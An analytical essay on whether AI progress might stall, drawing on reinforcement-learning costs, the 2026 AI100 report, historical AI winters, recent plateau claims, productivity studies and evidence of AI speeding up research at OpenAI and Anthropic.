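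Spending on reinforcement learning could still grow very fast at first because it started from almost nothing. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, probably cost about $1 million. A rich company could spend 1,000 times that without exceeding the cost of a large pretraining run. After that, it can increase spending on reinforcement learning only as fast as its whole compute budget grows. A further tenfold increase would take 17 months if the budget grows fivefold a year, but almost six years if it grows by half each year.

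A developer pays for pretraining once and spreads the cost over every later use, but reasoning for 100 times as long makes every question cost about 100 times as much. Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning achieves much of its effect by teaching models to reason for longer, which would make each use more expensive. If he is right, AI might be able to do a job years before it can do so at a competitive cost.

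Epoch AI replies that high running costs are temporary, because the price of any given level of performance falls quickly. The cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-2 has dropped steeply, which supports this. But training on similar puzzles may have exaggerated the drop, so prices for less familiar work could fall more slowly.

Suppose an AI system can do a certain job, but costs 100 times a person's wage. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year and chips deliver 35 per cent more computation for the same money each year, the system's cost will fall to the person's wage in about three and a half years. If only the chips improve, it will take 15 years. Epoch's reply is convincing as long as algorithms keep improving at roughly their past rate. But it doesn't answer Ord's point about the next improvement, because making last year's performance cheaper doesn't by itself produce a better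 model, though it does free up compute for finding one.

Ord's argument is good evidence that progress driven by reinforcement learning will slow if budgets stop growing quickly. It is weaker evidence for a long stall, because developers could find a more informative training signal than pass or fail, such as the value functions that Ilya Sutskever proposes. That would change how much models improve for a given amount of compute, which the argument depends on.

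### The AI100 report

In November 2026 a panel of 12 experts for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) concluded that scaling was already running into limits. AI100, based at Stanford University, publishes such an assessment every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel, whose members include Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

The report attributes the main advances of the past five years to scaling. According to Constantin, it holds that new, high-quality data is now running short and that compute for leading models costs too much, so the next phase will depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The report also warns that AI "is not yet paying its way". Investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, and Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 per cent of the gains in American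 shares in 2025, but the panel finds no corresponding effect in economic statistics or company returns.

*AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's finding that data and compute constraints are moving the frontier towards reasoning and extra compute at the time of use. Both were already part of current techniques in 2026, so the panel is describing a change of emphasis within those techniques, not forecasting a stall. Its last finding is that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be just as surprising.

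It is plausible that data is running short, given the estimates for human text. But if the shortage were already holding pretraining back, we would expect the loss of the newest models to be falling more slowly, and OpenAI claims that it fell faster in 2026. One company's figures don't refute the panel, but they are the most direct evidence available.

The shift to reasoning also avoids only one of the two constraints. Longer reasoning needs no new human text, but it does need more chips and electricity. If compute is already too expensive, longer reasoning will become too expensive as well unless algorithms improve. The panel's forecast therefore depends mostly on the smarter algorithms in its list, which are the hardest item to predict.

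Saying that something "costs too much" is also a judgement about its returns. Investors were still buying Anthropic's shares on a record scale that month. If they have overestimated what the company will earn, money could become scarce long before power, chips or data reach a physical limit.

The AI Index, also from Stanford and published earlier in 2026, gives a more optimistic impression. Mint summarises it as showing that AI "isn't plateauing" but accelerating. The Index mainly records how capable systems have become, while the AI100 panel's warning concerns the inputs for the next generation. Both can be correct, because capabilities can still be accelerating when those inputs are running short. The Index also documents the weakness of synthetic data, and Data Stewards drew on it to warn of a ceiling.

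## Earlier AI slowdowns and how far the analogy holds

Nobody has yet seen how today's AI would fare if data, chips or money ran short, but earlier AI research fell short of its backers' expectations, and researchers call the periods that followed "AI winters". In 1984 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that funding would collapse if, for example, autonomous vehicles failed to appear, and a winter set in about five years later. But a winter is a loss of money and confidence, and technical progress can continue through one or stop long before it.

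### Machine translation and early symbolic AI

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed the press a computer that translated Russian sentences into English using 250 words and six grammar rules (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment*). Newspapers reported that Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that in five years, "perhaps three", computers might translate in important areas of several languages (quoted in Hutchins, 2004).

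Ordinary text proved much harder than the chosen sentences, because many words have several meanings and only the context shows which is right. Ten years later, one system translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". Another gave "onion/bow" as one of the plants in a biology experiment. Both examples come from ALPAC (1966), a committee set up by the American agencies that paid for the research. It cited a test in which readers of uncorrected machine translations in physics were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and understood 29 per cent less. When the Georgetown project tried correcting machine output in 1962, the work took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

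The ALPAC committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. But the committee's reasons were partly economic, since human translators were cheap and plentiful. It said its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need. Technical work also continued after the cuts. The University of Texas kept its project going until 1975, and Georgetown's system was already in use at two laboratories. Free translation of ordinary text, good enough for most people to use, arrived in the 2000s, about fifty years after Dostert's forecast.

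Symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and reasons by explicit rules, had a similar start. An early program proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. In 1957 one of its creators, Herbert Simon, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The philosopher Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the chess program written by Simon's group had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction.

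The British government's main science funder asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. His survey, published with other scientists' replies by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) in *Lighthill Report*, blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has b options at each step, a plan of d steps can take b^d forms. A chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering 1.5 million sequences, and looking six ahead means 1.8 billion. With a computer 1,000 times as fast, the program could look only

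ln 1,000 / ln 35 ≈ 1.9

moves further ahead. Programs could avoid this by using human knowledge to ignore most options, but then each new subject needed its own knowledge. Lighthill's best example of success was a program that worked out chemical structures from laboratory data, using a great deal of detailed chemistry.

Lighthill had spent only two months on the subject. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill's survey named many authors but no specific papers. Even so, Lighthill was right about the obstacle to general-purpose search. British confidence in AI stayed low for almost a decade, until a 1982 review led to new funding.

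### Expert systems

By then, expert systems had become a business. These programs contain hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which programmers write after interviewing specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to check and complete customers' orders, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan started its "Fifth Generation" project and the United States started its Strategic Computing Initiative. Both aimed at much more general abilities.

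In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) explains that expert systems failed because they were brittle. Specialists rely on common sense they never think to mention, so the rules left it out. A medical program might follow every rule about antibiotic doses without detecting that a clerk had swapped a patient's age and weight. Programmers could add a rule for that mistake, but not for every similar one.

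By the end of the 1980s AI had such a poor reputation that when Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to keep the term off her job applications. The collapse was partly commercial, because ordinary workstations became good enough to replace the expensive computers that companies had sold for running AI programs. Researchers lost money and prestige, but the field kept advancing. Businesses continued to use rule-based software, and machine learning, which builds predictive models from data, grew quickly in the 1990s under its own name. Even so, it took about another thirty years to produce programs that could discuss almost any specialist subject with some common sense, and these learnt from text instead of following hand-written rules.

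### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

The third episode began before the other two had ended. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks, and The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence". The perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that this design can solve only a limited class of problems.

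A standard example of a function that a perceptron can't compute, whatever its weights, is "one or the other but not both". Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The output must be no when both inputs are off, so θ can't be negative. It must be yes when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Their sum then exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the perceptron also outputs yes when both inputs are on.

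A second layer of units solves the problem, but a practical way to train several layers became widely known only in 1986. Removing this mathematical obstacle didn't produce the promised results. According to Mitchell, the networks of the 1980s and 1990s did well on simple examples but didn't scale up to complex ones. They also needed far more data and much faster chips. In 2012 AlexNet, trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, showed how well neural networks could perform with both. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold between 1986 and 2012.

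AlexNet came 43 years after *Perceptrons*. Lack of funding explains some of the delay, but no budget in 1975 could have bought the computers of 2012. Both sides of today's argument can use this episode. Neural networks, which eventually succeeded symbolic AI, already existed in outline when symbolic AI ran into trouble. This suggests that today's research may also contain the successor to current methods, but neural networks then took four decades to become useful.

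### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus thought the early forecasters had made the same mistake of taking early success on easy cases for the start of a continuous path to the goal. He later called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus compared it to the first man to climb a tree claiming progress towards the moon. Bar-Hillel had already described the same mistake in machine translation, where researchers quickly solved many problems and assumed they were nearly finished. They had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

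Mitchell restates the fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples include claims that Deep Blue was the first step of an AI revolution and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a step towards general intelligence.

Recognising the fallacy removes early success as a reason for optimism, but it gives no reason to expect failure. Dreyfus recognised this and described two ways progress could disappoint. It might become steadily harder, as accelerating an object does near the speed of light, or it might need a completely different approach, as the tree-climber would to reach the moon.

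Dreyfus argued for the second. He thought that a chess player notices a promising part of the board without checking every piece, and that a digital computer can't do anything similar. This part of his case now looks weak, since programs on digital computers play far better than any person. He was closer to the truth about explicit rules, because the systems that could finally handle images and ordinary language learnt from examples. In his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert made fun of Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Papert was right that it was possible, but it took 56 years for a robot arm, built by Google DeepMind, to win 13 of 29 matches against human players in 2024.

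GPT-3 has turned out to be Mitchell's weakest example. Developers reached GPT-4 largely by scaling up the same method, and they still begin training today's systems with it. GPT-3 was therefore an early step in a long run of progress, whether or not that progress leads to general AI. Mitchell also listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved harder than expected. ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later, while robots that can do general housework are still not an ordinary product.

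### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good modern test because the forecasts had dates. Mitchell quotes a 2015 *Guardian* headline about readers becoming permanent back-seat passengers from 2020, and a 2016 forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. In 2019, Tesla's head, Elon Musk, promised over a million within about a year.

Early work on self-driving cars had been encouraging for decades. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98 per cent of a journey across the United States, while people worked the pedals. Most of the difficulty lay in the remaining 2 per cent. If a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and engineers halve the rate each year, they will need ten years to reach one mistake every million miles. The car will improve at a constant rate but still need a driver until near the end of that time. A long wait can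 therefore result from a high standard of reliability, even when no new idea is needed.

Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is about 57,000 a day, compared with roughly 40 million trips a day for Uber worldwide. As of early 2026, nobody sold a car that could drive itself wherever and whenever a person could.

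The forecasts were badly wrong about scale, but the technology didn't stall. Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. Waymo kept expanding because Alphabet and other investors continued to fund it. An observer who judged the technology by the failed companies would have missed its progress.

The analogy with general AI is strongest for work in which rare mistakes have very serious consequences. An AI agent that gets legal filings right 98 per cent of the time may still need a lawyer to read every page. In much other work, people can easily check a draft or tolerate a few errors, so unreliable systems are still useful and can earn money while they improve.

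### Plateaus announced since 2022

Optimists have a long record of false forecasts, but in the past few years sceptics have acquired one too.

In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that larger models might already be approaching diminishing returns on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and that AI would need to combine neural networks with explicit symbols. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which used mostly the same method as its predecessors on a larger scale. OpenAI reported that it scored 40 per cent higher than GPT-3.5 on internal tests of factual accuracy. This improvement needed no new technique, and it refuted the suggestion that scaling was about to stop improving models.

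Marcus's other claim has held up better. GPT-4 still invented facts, and some later improvements came from letting models write and run ordinary programs, which are made of explicit symbols. In 2025 he called this a vindication, but it is a partial one, because the models use symbolic tools much as a person uses a calculator, and developers didn't have to replace the neural network at the centre.

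In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and was not reliably better at programming. Reuters then reported, in a paraphrase, that Ilya Sutskever thought the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. It quoted him as saying that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that "everyone is looking for the next thing". He did not predict that AI would stop improving. He also had an interest in playing down scaling, since his new company had much less money for compute than its rivals.

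OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for developers within five months. But one disappointing model is weak evidence of a plateau. Andrej Karpathy noted at the release that each half-step in OpenAI's version numbers had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. If a whole step takes a hundredfold increase, a tenfold increase should produce about half the improvement, even if returns to compute haven't fallen.

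OpenAI had already released o1 when these reports appeared, and over the next year most of the visible progress came from reasoning models like it. That progress made the claim about pretraining less relevant but didn't show it was false. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 suggest that any plateau in pretraining was temporary.

GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 after more than two years of high expectations. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and some commentators asked whether AI would get much better. Part of the disappointment was with the product, because a fault sent users to weaker versions of the model on the first day and OpenAI had removed an older model that many people liked.

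METR's measured time horizon grew at about its long-run rate between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and faster over the next six months. These results refute the claim that progress had stalled in 2025, at least for software tasks. They don't show whether much larger pretraining runs would still have been worthwhile, because GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate.

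Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that limitations measured since 2019 have been overcome within months, but add that the trend could still stop. Three false alarms do little to rule that out, because critics would probably have announced plateaus in these years even if a real one were coming in 2028. The false alarms do show that inferring a plateau from one release is unreliable, especially when laboratories are already testing another method. They also fit stacked S-curves, in which a new method takes over as an old one levels off.

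### How today's position differs

Today's AI differs most clearly from earlier AI in its breadth. Lighthill observed that programs worked only when people had supplied detailed knowledge of one subject, and expert systems had the same weakness. A single language model now writes programs, translates and answers questions about law and medicine without separate rules for each. This breadth is good evidence that today's methods have overcome the obstacle that stopped symbolic AI, but weaker evidence that they can reach general AI, because it may come from equally broad training data.

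Customers also matter more now than in earlier slowdowns. In 1966 ALPAC found little need for machine translation, whereas AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Customers can keep paying for existing systems after investors lose interest in better ones, and that money could fund at least some research. Revenue doesn't prove that a technology will keep improving, though, as expert systems showed.

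Hardware makes the comparison less reassuring, because earlier progress in computers didn't depend on AI. ALPAC noted that work on language processing had played a minor part in that progress, which the computer industry funded itself. Later, video game players paid for much of the development of the graphics chips behind AlexNet. Computers therefore became thousands of times faster despite two AI winters, and neural networks eventually benefited. Today AI is the main reason companies buy the most advanced chips. If AI fell short of their expectations, progress in those chips would probably slow too, so an idea that needed much more compute might take longer to become practical than neural networks did after 1986.

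The field has far more researchers now. A handful of groups did most of the American work on machine translation before 1966, whereas OpenAI alone now has thousands of employees. More people can try more ideas at once, which should shorten the search for a successor. Sutskever complains that most of them work on the same approach, which would reduce this benefit.

AI's dependence on its funders' expectations has changed less than any other feature of the earlier slowdowns. In those slowdowns, a few public agencies paid for the research, and one critical report could do great damage. The money now comes from many companies and countries, so no committee could end it. But developers need to impress investors with each generation of models to fund a more expensive one, and a single serious disappointment could affect all developers at once. Even if American AI investment fell by 90 per cent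 from the $285.9 billion that Mint reported, it would be about $29 billion a year. By comparison, the whole American machine-translation effort cost at most $20 million over ten years, or perhaps $200 million in today's money. Such a fall would end the rapid growth of training runs, but researchers would still have far more money for new ideas than in any earlier winter.

### What three episodes can support

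The best argument for taking the history seriously is how late the promised results arrived.

| Forecast | Promised wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Useful machine translation (Dostert, 1954) | 3–5 years | About 50 years |
| A computer as chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 10 years | 40 years |
| Machines able to do any work a person can (Simon, 1960) | 20 years | More than 66 years |
| Self-driving cars for everyone (press, 2015) | 5 years | More than 11 years |

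Chess took four times as long as predicted. If a forecast that general AI is five years away were wrong by the same factor, general AI would take twenty years, just long enough to count as a long stall. But this list consists of famous failures, which writers about AI winters have good reason to choose. Forecasts have also been too pessimistic. Shortly before AlphaGo beat a top professional at Go in 2016, many experts thought such a win was about a decade away.

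Three failures out of three are also weaker evidence than they seem of how often waves of AI fall short. If the true failure rate were only 37 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of three in a row. The episodes weren't independent, since the perceptron and early symbolic AI lost support at around the same time and partly for the same reasons. Deep learning since 2012, if counted as a separate wave, hasn't yet failed.

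Whether the record supports the no-successor claim depends on what counts as a successor. The field has usually found another productive method fairly quickly. Expert systems became a business within about ten years of Lighthill's survey, and machine learning was growing soon after expert systems collapsed. But none of those methods was adequate for general AI, so anyone who predicted a long stall in 1966, 1973 or 1988 was right. The same prediction would also have been right in 1960 or 1999, when the field was not in a winter. General AI was far away for most of the field's history, and the winters add little information about how far.

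Given this history, we can reasonably assign a substantial probability to current techniques falling short of general AI, even though they are popular and profitable. A promising idea may also have to wait decades until computing is cheap enough for it to work. But we can't use history to estimate the probability that the next wait will exceed twenty years. That depends on how many breakthroughs are missing and how close today's systems are to general AI, and we can learn almost nothing about either from the systems of 1973.

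## Evidence from real work and from AI research itself

How today's AI performs in real jobs is a better guide than benchmarks to how close it is to general AI, partly because real work is a harder test. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions, all the necessary files and a fixed way of marking, while an employee often has to find out what the customer wants, rely on things nobody wrote down, and deal with mistakes that surface months later. If AI clearly makes people more productive under those conditions, training for tests can't explain the improvement.

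A weak effect is much harder to interpret, because the AI may be bad at the job or the firm may not have learnt to use it. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, largely because their owners first had to redesign buildings and routines planned around steam. An economist measuring output in 1900 could easily have concluded that the motor itself was of little use.

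### Amdahl's law

Even a firm that adopts AI at once may gain little if AI helps with only part of each job. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the same point about processors in 1967. If a tool makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose AI makes 60 per cent of a job ten times faster. The job then takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it becomes about 2.2 times faster. If AI did its 60 per cent instantly, the job would still be only 2.5 times faster, because a person has to do the rest.

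| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few parts of a job. A twofold gain today could therefore come from AI that will still do only 60 per cent of the job decades from now, or from AI that will do 99 per cent in three years. To tell these apart, we need to know whether AI's share of the job is growing.

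### Programmers with and without AI

Programming is the occupation with the best data. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

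The tools in that trial are now old. In new data that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. The estimates probably understate the time saved, because many developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR therefore had to redesign the experiment. The developers' reluctance suggests that AI had become useful, although the first trial had shown how badly developers can misjudge this.

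*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose management had told them to double their output. The number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The order itself accounted for a rise of only about 9 per cent. Developers' output grew once they started using AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use.

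That delay matters for diffusion because if people who are required to use a tool need nine months to get its full benefit, a survey taken after three months will understate that benefit. But developers also worked about one more day a month, and more often outside office hours, so AI does not account for all of the gain. The researchers also lacked the records needed to tell whether some of the extra fixes repaired faults in AI-written code.

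In September 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Amdahl's law can account for the gap between coding and releases. If coding is 36 per cent of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times faster, releases rise by a factor of 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or about 1.3. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. Amdahl's law doesn't explain why downloads didn't rise with releases. Perhaps users have only so much time for new software, or the extra releases were not very good.

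### Company earnings and AI revenue

The effect is even harder to find in company accounts. The consultancy McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent.

The share of firms reporting gains can stay flat while the gains grow, since a firm that gained 1 per cent last year and 5 per cent this year counts once in each survey. Competition can also hide the effect of AI, because if every law firm halves the time it spends on a contract, clients will soon insist on paying less, and profits may not change. McKinsey's result fits the AI100 panel's verdict that AI is "not yet paying its way", but it is also consistent with AI being very capable and firms being slow to make use of it.

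Revenue at the companies that sell AI has grown much faster than their customers' profits. OpenAI put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025, and in September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it had reached almost $70 billion. In August, Reuters cited an unnamed source who said Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. These figures are unaudited run rates, which scale up revenue from a short recent period to a full year. Even if the two latest figures are right, their total of about $135 billion is only about 1 per cent of what American employers pay in wages and salaries.

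Revenue growth has also sped up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. He points out that much of this acceleration comes from the mix of companies, since OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with six times the revenue of another and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the smaller one grows tenfold. Their combined revenue rises 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

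Customers who renew and expand their contracts presumably find AI useful, so the revenue is good evidence that AI does valuable work. But sales could keep growing for years after AI stopped improving, so they don't help much in judging whether its abilities are near a limit.

### How AI could speed up its own development

AI companies are a better place to look for a ceiling, because slow diffusion explains much less there. Their researchers get the newest models first and know how to use them. How much AI helps them is also relevant to the no-successor claim.

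*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback loop in which better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which then produce better AI from the same amount of compute. The paper measures algorithms by how efficiently they use compute. By one measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

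Whether the loop can keep accelerating without more staff or compute depends on three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. The condition is

E = a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, without any help from AI. It is usually well below 1 because researchers find the easy ideas first. The variable b is the effect of AI's capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability.

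Suppose efficiency doubles. If E is 0.7, new improvements arrive 2^0.7, or 1.62, times as fast. But efficiency is now twice as high, so its percentage growth rate has fallen by 19 per cent and the acceleration dies out. If E is 1.2, improvements arrive 2.3 times as fast and the growth rate rises by 15 per cent. E could stay below 1 even if AI did all the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough or experiments needed more compute than the company had.

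Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the available data that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 15 per cent compounds to a 4-fold gain in productivity, and 9 per cent to a 2.4-fold gain. They add that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

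Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses the same model but thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the inputs are. Both put the loop below the threshold, but this wouldn't mean a stall, because a loop that can't sustain itself still speeds up research for as long as companies keep adding compute and staff.

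The loop could also fall short if AI got better at the narrow skills that raise efficiency, such as making training code run faster, but not at most other work. Progress inside the companies would then look very fast while general AI remained far away.

### OpenAI's research agents

In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. The definition doesn't say how often the system has to succeed, so a system that often fails could still qualify.

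A second OpenAI post titled *Research acceleration*, dated 18 November 2026, gives success rates for tasks its researchers hand to agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the figures in the first two rows below. The other rows come from fitting a METR-style curve to those figures, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric mean of the two ends of its time range.

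| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Naam's main evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. Using OpenAI's monthly data, adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he gets an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes. With Google's figures, he gets about nine minutes. When he instead predicts the horizons from the models' benchmark scores, he gets 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts he criticises implied.

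Naam's evidence is a serious reason to doubt that a benchmark horizon describes real work. But part of the gap exists because METR times newcomers to a project, and Naam accepts that someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold.

The 80 per cent horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible as written, an agent has to succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. If 20 per cent are impossible, it has to succeed on all the others. Naam says reasonable adjustments don't change his conclusions much, but those adjustments depend on guessing how many requests were faulty.

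Researchers also change what they delegate, so the success rate understates progress if they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstates it if they learn which tasks suit an agent. Success also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run, but at only 25 per cent of requests to write software for running models. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

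Together, the data show agents becoming useful for longer tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. If reliability plateaued, people would have to keep checking AI's work, and general AI could be delayed for a long time, much as the difficulty of achieving the last few per cent of reliability delayed self-driving cars. Seven months is too short a period to show that reliability has plateaued.

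### The speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and the company used its own models to classify it. But Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Amdahl's law explains why the two results are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

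Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a larger effect. Staff from the non-profit spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

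Part of the estimated acceleration depends on models that the public can't use. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate was about 1.7 times the old rate before METR included the newest internal models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help.

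Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he also wrote that AI is speeding up research "but it’s hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on the company for access.

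The public evidence is also consistent with other explanations. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look fast. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

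Staff opinions add little evidence. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the framing of its questions. This caution is reasonable, given the developers who felt faster while working more slowly.

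The amount of code produced is a less subjective measure. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple model where research output is proportional to code^x × other work^(1−x), an eightfold rise in code alone multiplies output by 8^x, which is about 2.8 if x is one half but only about 1.7 if x is one quarter.

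A commenter on Kwa's post says the extra code could be worth less if a team tests many more ideas because testing has become easier, but finds good ones only about as often as before.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because its researchers also use agents heavily. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, whose median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team for three months to keep their coding agents. But on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17 per cent faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, rather than twice as fast. The comparison is rough, because the periods overlap and the two versions may differ, but it makes it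 more plausible that catching up explains part of Anthropic's result.

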